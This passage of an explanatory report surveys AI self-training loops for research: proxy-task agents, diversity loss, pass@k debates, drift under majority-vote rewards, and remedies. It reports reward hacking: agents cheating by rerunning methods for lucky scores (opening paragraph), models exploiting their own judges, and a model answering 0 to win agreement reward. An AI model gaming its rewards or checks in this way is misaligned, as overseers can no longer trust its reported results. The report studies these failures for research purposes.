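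Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran a method to try for a higher score, a deliberate use of the winner's curse. Only one such attempt reached the top three for its failure.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best method had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agents in this experiment optimized the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

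### Does skill on proxy tasks carry over?

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that had no automatic score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and gave an agent six days to write its own paper on it. Each agent had $3,000 of model usage, GPU credits and internet access, but couldn't look up the answer because the findings weren't public. The original authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

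One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They had human help with only one technical fault. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

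The agents' main failures were in judgement. Both started with hypotheses that resembled the authors' early ideas, then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked and argued that no such signal exists, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. A proxy task spares an agent most of these decisions, because its designers have already chosen the data and decided what counts as success.

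The agents also had a reviewer model that read each draft, and it never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer like this could drive reinforcement learning, but caution that they can't establish its accuracy. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't measure the reviewer's true positive rate. A reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record, and its Youden's J would be zero. One of the outside review tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight.

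The harness may have held the model back. The agents used OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and a bug forced it to restart the session 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, losing some of the agent's context each time. To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent found real data, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and again produced an underpowered study with no new contribution. They had put less effort into preparing Codex, so a better harness might still help.

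The sample is also tiny, with two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. These objections limit how far the result generalises, but they don't explain away the failures, because the reviewers pointed to visible flaws in the experiments and the reasoning.

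Claude Opus 4.8 took part in many of these studies, so its results allow a rough comparison between proxy tasks and open-ended research. On TasteVal its multiplier was 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, which makes it about as efficient as the best human attempt. It also found all the methods in Anthropic's main alignment experiments. Yet neither of its papers came close to acceptance. At least for this model, scoring well on proxy tasks was not enough to succeed at open-ended research. Opus 5.5 has a multiplier almost three times as high and may do better on open questions.

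A training loop also raises the question of whether practice on proxy tasks makes a model better at open-ended research. So far, the evidence is limited to new tasks of the same form as the training tasks. RSI-Dojo's models improved on post-training problems they had not seen, and Faraday's training on machine learning papers helped it replicate figures from other sciences. A direct test would give the trained and untrained versions of a model the same unpublished questions and have experts grade the resulting papers without knowing which version wrote them. An expert needs days to review each paper, so this test could be used to check a loop occasionally but not to supply its rewards.

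How much this transfer matters depends on how much of AI development is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most progress comes from improving well-defined scores, a loop trained on proxy tasks could contribute a great deal even if it never writes an acceptable paper.

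## Loss of diversity when a model trains on its accepted ideas

A training loop for research needs a model that keeps proposing different ideas. Training the model on its accepted ideas tends to make its proposals less varied, even if every accepted idea is good.

Suppose a model proposes two equally good ideas equally often, but one is harder to implement. The verifier accepts the easy idea 90% of the time and the hard one 60% of the time, because the hard one's code crashes more often. Each time developers refit the model to its accepted ideas, the ratio of easy to hard ideas grows by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After ten rounds, the model proposes the easy idea 58 times as often as the hard one. By the same odds rule, refitting removes good ideas that often fail the check as well as bad ones.

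### Convergence on the highest reward

In a simplified setting, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved where this process ends. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that shows users four pictures for each request. The pictures that users pick can end up in datasets for training later models. In the mathematical version, a model generates K outputs, and a person picks one with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward. The next model learns only from the picks. If K is very large, the probability of an output x changes in each round according to

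$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

If one output's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's grows by about 10.5% per round, which compounds to a factor of 148 after 50 rounds. Under the theorem, for any K of at least two, the model converges to its original distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward, and the probability of every other output goes to zero.

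Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. So the loop improves quickly while its outputs differ in reward, but improving reduces those differences.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports this loss of diversity in a real image model. Repeated selection on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, produced more and more airplanes because airplanes had the highest preference score. A picture of a frog is just as correct as one of an airplane, but it had a lower score.

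Under the theorem, some variety can remain, because outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. GRPO can reduce variety even among tied outputs. Rad and colleagues divide a model's answers to a prompt into recurring kinds and show that, if the verifier is more accurate than chance, the correct kind that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others. The model samples that kind more often, so training reinforces it more often, which makes it more common still.

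Adding original data in every round limits the loss of diversity. If half of each round's data comes from the original distribution, no output can fall below half its original probability. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r stays above its starting value, although selection can no longer raise it to the maximum.

### Average reward and best reward

Loss of diversity does a theorem prover little harm on any one theorem, because it doesn't need a second proof once it has a reliable one. The lost techniques may still matter for later theorems. Research ideas, by contrast, differ greatly in value, and developers mostly want the best one, so a hundred copies of the same idea are worth little more than one.

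Suppose safe ideas always score 1, while risky ideas score 10 5% of the time and 0 otherwise. A risky idea averages 0.5, so training to maximise average reward favours safe ideas. But a batch of 100 risky ideas has a 99.4% chance of including at least one that scores 10.

If the model proposes both kinds equally often, its average score is 0.75, and a batch of 100 has a 92% chance of including an idea that scores 10. If training reduces the share of risky ideas to 2%, the average rises to 0.99, but the chance of a 10 falls to about 10%. Developers who watched only the average would see steady progress. Similarly, in the nanoGPT environment, two simple changes came to dominate the proposals, and the average reward rose while the best reward did not.

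### The dispute over pass@k

More evidence of narrowing comes from mathematics, where researchers can check hundreds of attempts per problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more with many attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

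Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. In a simple example, strategy X solves 70% of problems and strategy Y solves the other 30%. A model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@256 of nearly 100%. If training raises the use of X to 99.9%, pass@1 rises to 70%. But the model now solves each of Y's problems in one attempt out of 1,000, so pass@256 falls to 77%.

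Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions more probable without adding new ones. On AIME competition problems, the untrained model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained one solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on easier problems. After training, a small model solved 29 school problems it had previously got wrong, but the untrained model also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

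Pass@k can give a model credit for wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a correct answer only if a judge also accepted the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model scored higher after reinforcement learning than before it at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

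That result depends on the verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge, although the researchers checked some by hand. Guessing is unlikely to explain all of the earlier results, because Yue and colleagues found the same reversal in code, where a guess almost never passes every test. They also read the rare correct answers to 25 of the hardest school problems and found that the untrained model had solved 24 of them by valid reasoning at least once.

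Another objection is that pass@256 can fall even when a model gains new abilities, since it may learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that ordinary training makes such losses likely. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, at which pass@256 is already virtually 100%. Further training on the problem can narrow the model's answers but can't noticeably raise its pass@256.

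Their own training run lost diversity. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The researchers then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the untrained model's. GRPO would learn nothing from eight failures, but their formulation gives a wrong answer a reward of −1, so the model can still learn what to avoid.

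A direct test for new abilities uses only problems that the starting model fails to solve before training. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collected problems that various small models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Three models trained with reinforcement learning solved 5% to 10% of the problems that their common starting model had missed, and a fourth, with a larger starting model, solved 21%. Two models that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions solved 59% and 66%, though they also had different starting models. Some of the smaller gains may be luck. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of going unsolved in 1,024 attempts, and the starting model would probably solve it in another 1,024.

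Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that a trade-off like the one between X and Y is unavoidable if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can. Any increase in pass@1 then lowers the success rate on at least one problem. But the proof assumes that the model uses each strategy equally often on every problem. A model that learned to recognise which problems need Y could avoid the loss. Liu also proves that, without sampling noise, the reversal can't happen if the model learns a separate policy for each problem. A real language model falls between these two cases, since it can adapt to the problem but uses the same parameters for every problem.

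There is strong evidence that common RLVR methods lose some rare solutions, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't add new ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), for example, reports that reinforcement learning in stages brought a model to a 100% pass rate on a family of artificial test problems. Losing rare solutions is serious for a self-training loop even if training also adds some new ones, because the next round can't learn from solutions the model no longer finds.

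### Repetition within and between models

Language models often repeat themselves even without a self-training loop. For the 2024 study *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 research ideas on a topic, and only about 200 were distinct. Newer models may do better, but at that rate, asking for thousands more ideas is a poor way to find new ones.

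Using several models may add less diversity than expected. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, found that models from different companies often gave very similar answers to open-ended requests. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. Research ideas might overlap less than metaphors, but the models learned from much of the same text.

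Human scientists who use AI may also be converging on fewer topics. Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million papers in a 2026 *Nature* study. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted research covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics. Most of this research used machine learning as a research tool, not language models that propose ideas. The study was also observational, and part of the difference may arise because AI is most useful in fields that already have plenty of data.

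### How to measure diversity

Developers can find duplicate ideas by comparing lists of numbers that represent their content, as Zhou and colleagues did with mathematics problems. The number of duplicates found depends on how similar two lists must be to count as a match, and on how the ideas are worded. The comparison rates "raise the learning rate" and "lower the learning rate" as nearly identical, although they are opposite ideas, and it can miss a duplicate that is phrased in unfamiliar terms.

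Another approach is to sort ideas into kinds and calculate an effective number of kinds:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here p_i is the share of ideas of kind i, so the sum is the chance that two randomly chosen ideas are of the same kind. In the example with acceptance rates of 90% and 60%, the effective number falls from 2 to 1.03 over ten rounds. A plain count would still be 2 as long as one hard idea remained. Both numbers depend on how the ideas are categorized. If "changes to the optimizer" is a single kind, a major new method counts the same as a small adjustment.

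Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's text is, and developers can calculate it without sorting the ideas. They can also raise it by sampling at a higher temperature, which makes improbable words more likely. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the untrained model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the untrained model's. Much of the added variety evidently did not help the model solve more problems.

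Pass@k counts only variety that leads to a success. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that it can rise either because a model finds its old solutions more reliably or because it has found new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends also reporting which problems a model could solve before training but not afterwards. In research, developers also have to retest apparent successes.

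None of these measures shows whether an idea is new to the field. In Si and colleagues' search for better training methods, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed extra rewards for answers that differ from others in the same group. The idea resembled one in a recent paper, which the model had not looked up.

### Remedies and their effect on the best result

More variety doesn't always produce a better result. In the GRPO environment of that search, 95% of GPT-5's ideas changed the algorithm, and the best reached an accuracy of 60.0%. Only 59% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas changed the algorithm. The rest adjusted settings, and one of those settings changes produced the search's best accuracy, 69.4%. A remedy for the loss of diversity should therefore improve the best result as well as a diversity score.

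Developers can address the problem directly by rewarding the best idea in a batch instead of the average. In the example with safe and risky ideas, the best of three safe ideas scores 1, while the best of three risky ones averages 1.4. With batches of eight, the risky ideas average 3.4. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, developers can train for pass@k. A small increase in the success rate p then has the value

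$$\frac{d}{dp}\bigl[1-(1-p)^k\bigr]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With k = 8, an improvement on a problem the model solves 1% of the time is worth about 120 times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time.

TTT-Discover, described earlier, applies the same principle and beat a human record with it, although on a task whose scores had little noise.

A novelty bonus rewards ideas for differing from earlier ones. The repetition penalty that Si and colleagues tried works similarly, but its effect on the best idea is unknown. Strange but useless ideas could also earn the bonus. According to Liu's theory, a diversity bonus can raise both pass@1 and pass@k only if the original training reduced coverage more than was necessary for its gain in pass@1.

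More randomness during training may help too. The model in *MATH-Beyond* that solved 21% of its previously unsolved problems had trained at a higher temperature and with a method for controlling entropy. But it was also larger than the other three models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra randomness contributed.

An archive preserves variety outside the model. It can keep the best program of each kind, so an unusual program survives even with a lower score, and a later idea can build on it. The search by Si and colleagues reused stored ideas in a simpler way and improved the best result. However, the comparison with independent sampling doesn't separate the effect of requesting completely new ideas from the effect of requesting combinations of old ones.

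Harder problems and outside help have produced some of the largest gains in coverage. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem. They chose ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it never solved. They then trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems and ran GRPO on problems selected to suit its current ability. They did this three times, remeasuring the model's ability each time.

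Across five starting models and three benchmarks, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Pass@1 also rose for all five models. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the results for individual models are uncertain. The worked solutions also add knowledge from outside the loop. Developers of the most capable model would probably have to get that knowledge from people.

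New problems may also help a research loop. Two safe ideas were enough for the single problem in the nanoGPT environment, but they would earn much less reward across thousands of problems that need different solutions. Cai and colleagues' results suggest including some problems just beyond what the model can solve, along with a few worked solutions.

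## Drift over many rounds and what holds it in check

Drift is the movement of a self-training loop, over many rounds, away from what its developers wanted from it. It can happen in three ways:

- The model's outputs move to where a fixed verifier is weak. In the earlier blind-spot example, papers with untuned baselines took over the loop although the verifier never changed.
- The verifier itself changes, because developers retrain it along with the model or because the two share parameters. If a model grades its answers by how often they agree, every update to the model also changes the grading.
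- False findings enter the store of accepted results and become premises for later work. An agent might conclude from one lucky run that smaller batches help, write this in its notes and design its next fifty experiments around it.

### Models that supply their own verdicts

In majority-vote training, a model attempts each problem many times, and every attempt that ends in the most common answer gets a reward of one, so the method needs no answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), using 32 attempts per problem. On two of three collections of mathematics problems, accuracy on separate tests rose about as much as it did with the true answers. On the third, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while accuracy with the true answers kept improving.

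After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. It received a perfect reward because all 32 attempts agreed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly about a problem and then gave 0 as its final answer, apparently because agreement on 0 earned a higher reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain this with a version of the odds rule. Let p₀ be the initial probability of the most common answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous round's model. If each round trains the model as far as the penalty allows, then after n rounds

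$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{n/\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time. If each round doubles the odds of the majority answer, the model gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time after ten rounds. Real updates move the model less far, but in the same direction. When He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, its default answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training just made the model more confident.

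He and colleagues also compared majority votes with four rewards based on the model's confidence. All five raised accuracy at first and later lowered it. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers very short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after around 1,000 updates, or about four passes through the data. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one model, a specialist in mathematics, remained stable during long training on majority votes, but it collapsed after about 200 updates when the reward was its own confidence.

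### Why majority votes work at first

These rewards contain no outside information about any single problem, but Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation for the early gains. Each training update combines many problems, and they estimate that less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a problem comes from that problem's own contribution. If wrong votes on different problems push the parameters in unrelated directions, quadrupling the batch only doubles the wrong votes' combined effect, while the useful signal that the problems share grows fourfold.

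On five models at the start of training, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within measurement error. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of the true verdicts at random, the expected direction did not change. Reversing the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones cut the cosine between the expected update and the true-answer update from 1 (the same direction) to 0.29, where 0 would mean unrelated directions. When the same rule reversed 31% of the verdicts, the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

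Wilson and colleagues trained for only 20 updates, too few to reach the collapses described above. Over those updates, the accuracy of the model's majority answer on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% when it trained on votes and to 84.5% when it trained on true answers. They also found that the errors of successive updates had a small common component, so the errors added up slightly faster than unrelated ones would. This is consistent with a slow drift, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only nine updates.

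### Loops that also write their own problems

R-Zero (2025) trains two models together, a questioner that writes mathematics problems and a solver that answers them. The majority vote among the solver's answers serves as the label. The questioner earns the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers agree with the vote. The roles resemble those in STP, the theorem-proving system with a conjecturer, but in STP, Lean checks the proofs. In R-Zero, both the problems and the labels change as the models change.

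Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran this loop for 15 rounds, starting from Qwen3-4B. They tested the solver on 500 separate problems with eight attempts at each:

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

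The solver's accuracy peaked in round 4 and by round 15 was far lower than in round 2. Accuracy also rose, levelled off and declined over 15 rounds with five other self-training methods.

Results from shorter experiments are more mixed. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents on questions from a proposer trained alongside them, gained little or nothing after the second round. *MM-Zero* (2026), a similar loop for models that read images, was still improving in its fifth round. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which starts with some human-labelled problems, reports that its self-made labels became more accurate over three rounds. These runs could easily have been too short to show a decline like R-Zero's.

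A model can also judge its own responses, which is what "self-rewarding" often means. Chen and colleagues report that models trained in these loops, too, learn to exploit their own judges.

### When findings become premises

In the earlier example of machine learning experiments, an idea that passed one test and an independent replication was good 93% of the time. That is excellent for a single result. But if a conclusion rests on ten such findings, needs all of them, and their errors are independent, the chance that it is sound is

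$$0.93^{10}\approx 0.48$$

For a 90% chance that all ten findings are right, each has to be right about 99% of the time. A third independent experiment on every finding would raise the chance for the whole chain to about 95%, but it would also reject a fifth of the remaining good findings.

If the errors have a common cause, such as one badly tuned baseline, the ten findings tend to be right or wrong together. The chain is then sound more than 48% of the time, but when it fails, much of the store may be wrong too.

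False premises can also make later filtering less effective. Suppose 5% of new ideas are good when they build on true findings, but only 1% are good when they build on a false one. With the same two experiments per idea, the share of accepted ideas that are good falls from 93% to 72%.

Later experiments offer some protection against false findings. A new optimizer based on a false finding will probably fail when tested. A false finding is more dangerous if it discourages further tests. Once the store contains the claim that a method doesn't work, the model may never propose that method again.

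Lean's kernel checks the proof of every lemma that a library theorem depends on, so a longer chain of lemmas doesn't make an invalid proof more likely. A lemma may not mean what its name suggests, but the final theorem still follows from what the lemma actually states.

### Anchors outside the loop

An anchor is a source of information that doesn't change with the model, such as new human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) modifies R-Zero by showing the questioner a few human-written problems as examples and including such problems in the solver's training. Wang and colleagues added outside data after the model in their own modified loop had stopped learning, and the model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a loop for geospatial reasoning, training on a fixed set of queries brought almost no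 further gains by the sixth round, but gains continued when the set doubled each round.

A held-out grader can show when a loop has started to drift, as long as developers never use its scores as rewards. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their true answers. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same update as on the other test sets, so the small set was enough to choose the best model. Goel and colleagues used a stronger judge for the same purpose in their research-planning study. But checking a small set many times brings back the winner's curse, because the best score may be partly luck.

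Developers can also freeze the grader. Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained model vote once on every problem and used the results as labels throughout training. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with fresh votes from the model being trained. Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced a much weaker learning signal. Both results may hold, since the first concerns accuracy over a long run and the second concerns the size of single updates. A frozen grader can't drift or improve, and the model can still learn to exploit its mistakes.

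Rerunning old experiments is the natural way to limit drift in a store of findings. Suppose the store has 1,000 findings, of which 70 are false. Retesting each one independently, with the earlier error rates, would catch about 66 of the false findings, but about 186 true ones would also fail. A failed rerun should therefore lead to another test, not immediate deletion. It makes sense to start with the findings that the most later work depends on.

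People are too slow to check every finding, but they can estimate the store's error rate by auditing a sample. If experts check 100 findings chosen at random and 7 are false, the 95% interval for the whole store's error rate is about 3% to 14%. A sample of this size is too small to detect a slight change but large enough to show a rise from 7% to 25%. The sample has to be random because experts who checked only the most striking results would learn little about the ordinary ones that later work takes for granted.

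### Growing batches

A loop can stop improving even with an accurate, fixed verifier, because every round learns from a limited number of accepted outputs. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, show this with a model whose outputs follow a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ². The ideal output is zero, and the filter accepts an output x with probability exp(−x²/2κ²), where κ sets how lenient it is. If the model's new mean is the average of n accepted outputs, then

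$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{\theta_t}{a}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_t)=\frac{\sigma^2}{a\,n},\qquad a=1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\kappa^2}$$

When σ equals κ, a is 2. Each round halves the old error but adds a new random one. With the same n in every round, the variance of the error settles at 2σ²/(3n). If n doubles each round, the variance eventually halves each round. Later rounds shrink early errors, so most of a fixed budget should go to them. The best plan here multiplies n by a each round, which means doubling it.

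Yang and colleagues prove a similar limit for a much wider class of models. With constant batches, the final reward has at least a 25% chance of falling short of the maximum by an amount proportional to 1/√n or more.

Yang and colleagues then trained an image model to remove noise from pictures of handwritten digits. The filter compared each result with the clean original, so the selection was about as reliable as it could be. With batches of constant size, quality at first rose as fast as with growing batches, then levelled off and finally got worse. The theory explains the plateau, while they attribute the decline to overfitting.

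In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B on its own solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping only those with the right final answer. The table compares the largest constant batch, the fastest linear growth and a batch that doubled every round. The harder problems have one or two extra clauses.

| Batch size | Standard problems | One extra clause | Two extra clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
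| Before training | 55.6% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Constant | 64.0% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Linear growth | 64.2% | 40.8% | 19.2% |
| Doubling | 65.7% | 47.3% | 20.7% |

Doubling helped most on the problems with one extra clause. On the others, its lead was only one or two points.

Using larger batches in later rounds reduces random error, but Yi and colleagues' theorem implies that it does not reduce a filter's bias. It also takes a lot of compute when each output is an experiment. A round in the nanoGPT environment starts at about 430 GPU-hours and would take around 440,000 after ten doublings.

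### Knowing when to stop

Without a held-out grader, developers have to rely on warning signs within the training loop. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, accuracy collapsed just as the model's reward and its distance from the starting model jumped. A monitor could detect that jump, but only once accuracy had begun to fall.

Wang and colleagues propose an earlier signal. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict:

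$$C_t=\bar\ell(D_t)-\bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

Here D_t is the data of round t, and ℓ̄ is the average prediction error per token of the small model fitted to the previous round's data. If the fit is exact, C_t equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. C_t can therefore be near zero either because the new data resemble the old or because a loss of variety offsets a change in content. The loop stops when C_t stays below 10% of its first value for two rounds in a row.

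In all six methods tested, C_t fell below that threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping by this rule gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without it, and came within a point of the best model in each run. The rule has a serious gap for a research loop, because C_t measures whether the text is new, and original but false findings would keep it high.

### Has anyone run such a loop on research?

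No research system described so far has trained a model over many rounds on its own accepted findings, with each round's findings serving as premises for the next. Si and colleagues measured the rewards and variety of their ideator's proposals over many epochs, but every idea started from the same baseline program. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* did add the results of the generator's own proposals to the records used for later forecasts, but it measured the quality of the forecasts and proposals, not whether conclusions stayed true as they accumulated.

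In their survey, Chen and colleagues found few loops of any kind that run without human review, and the fewest among systems that do AI research. A company may have run such a loop without reporting it.
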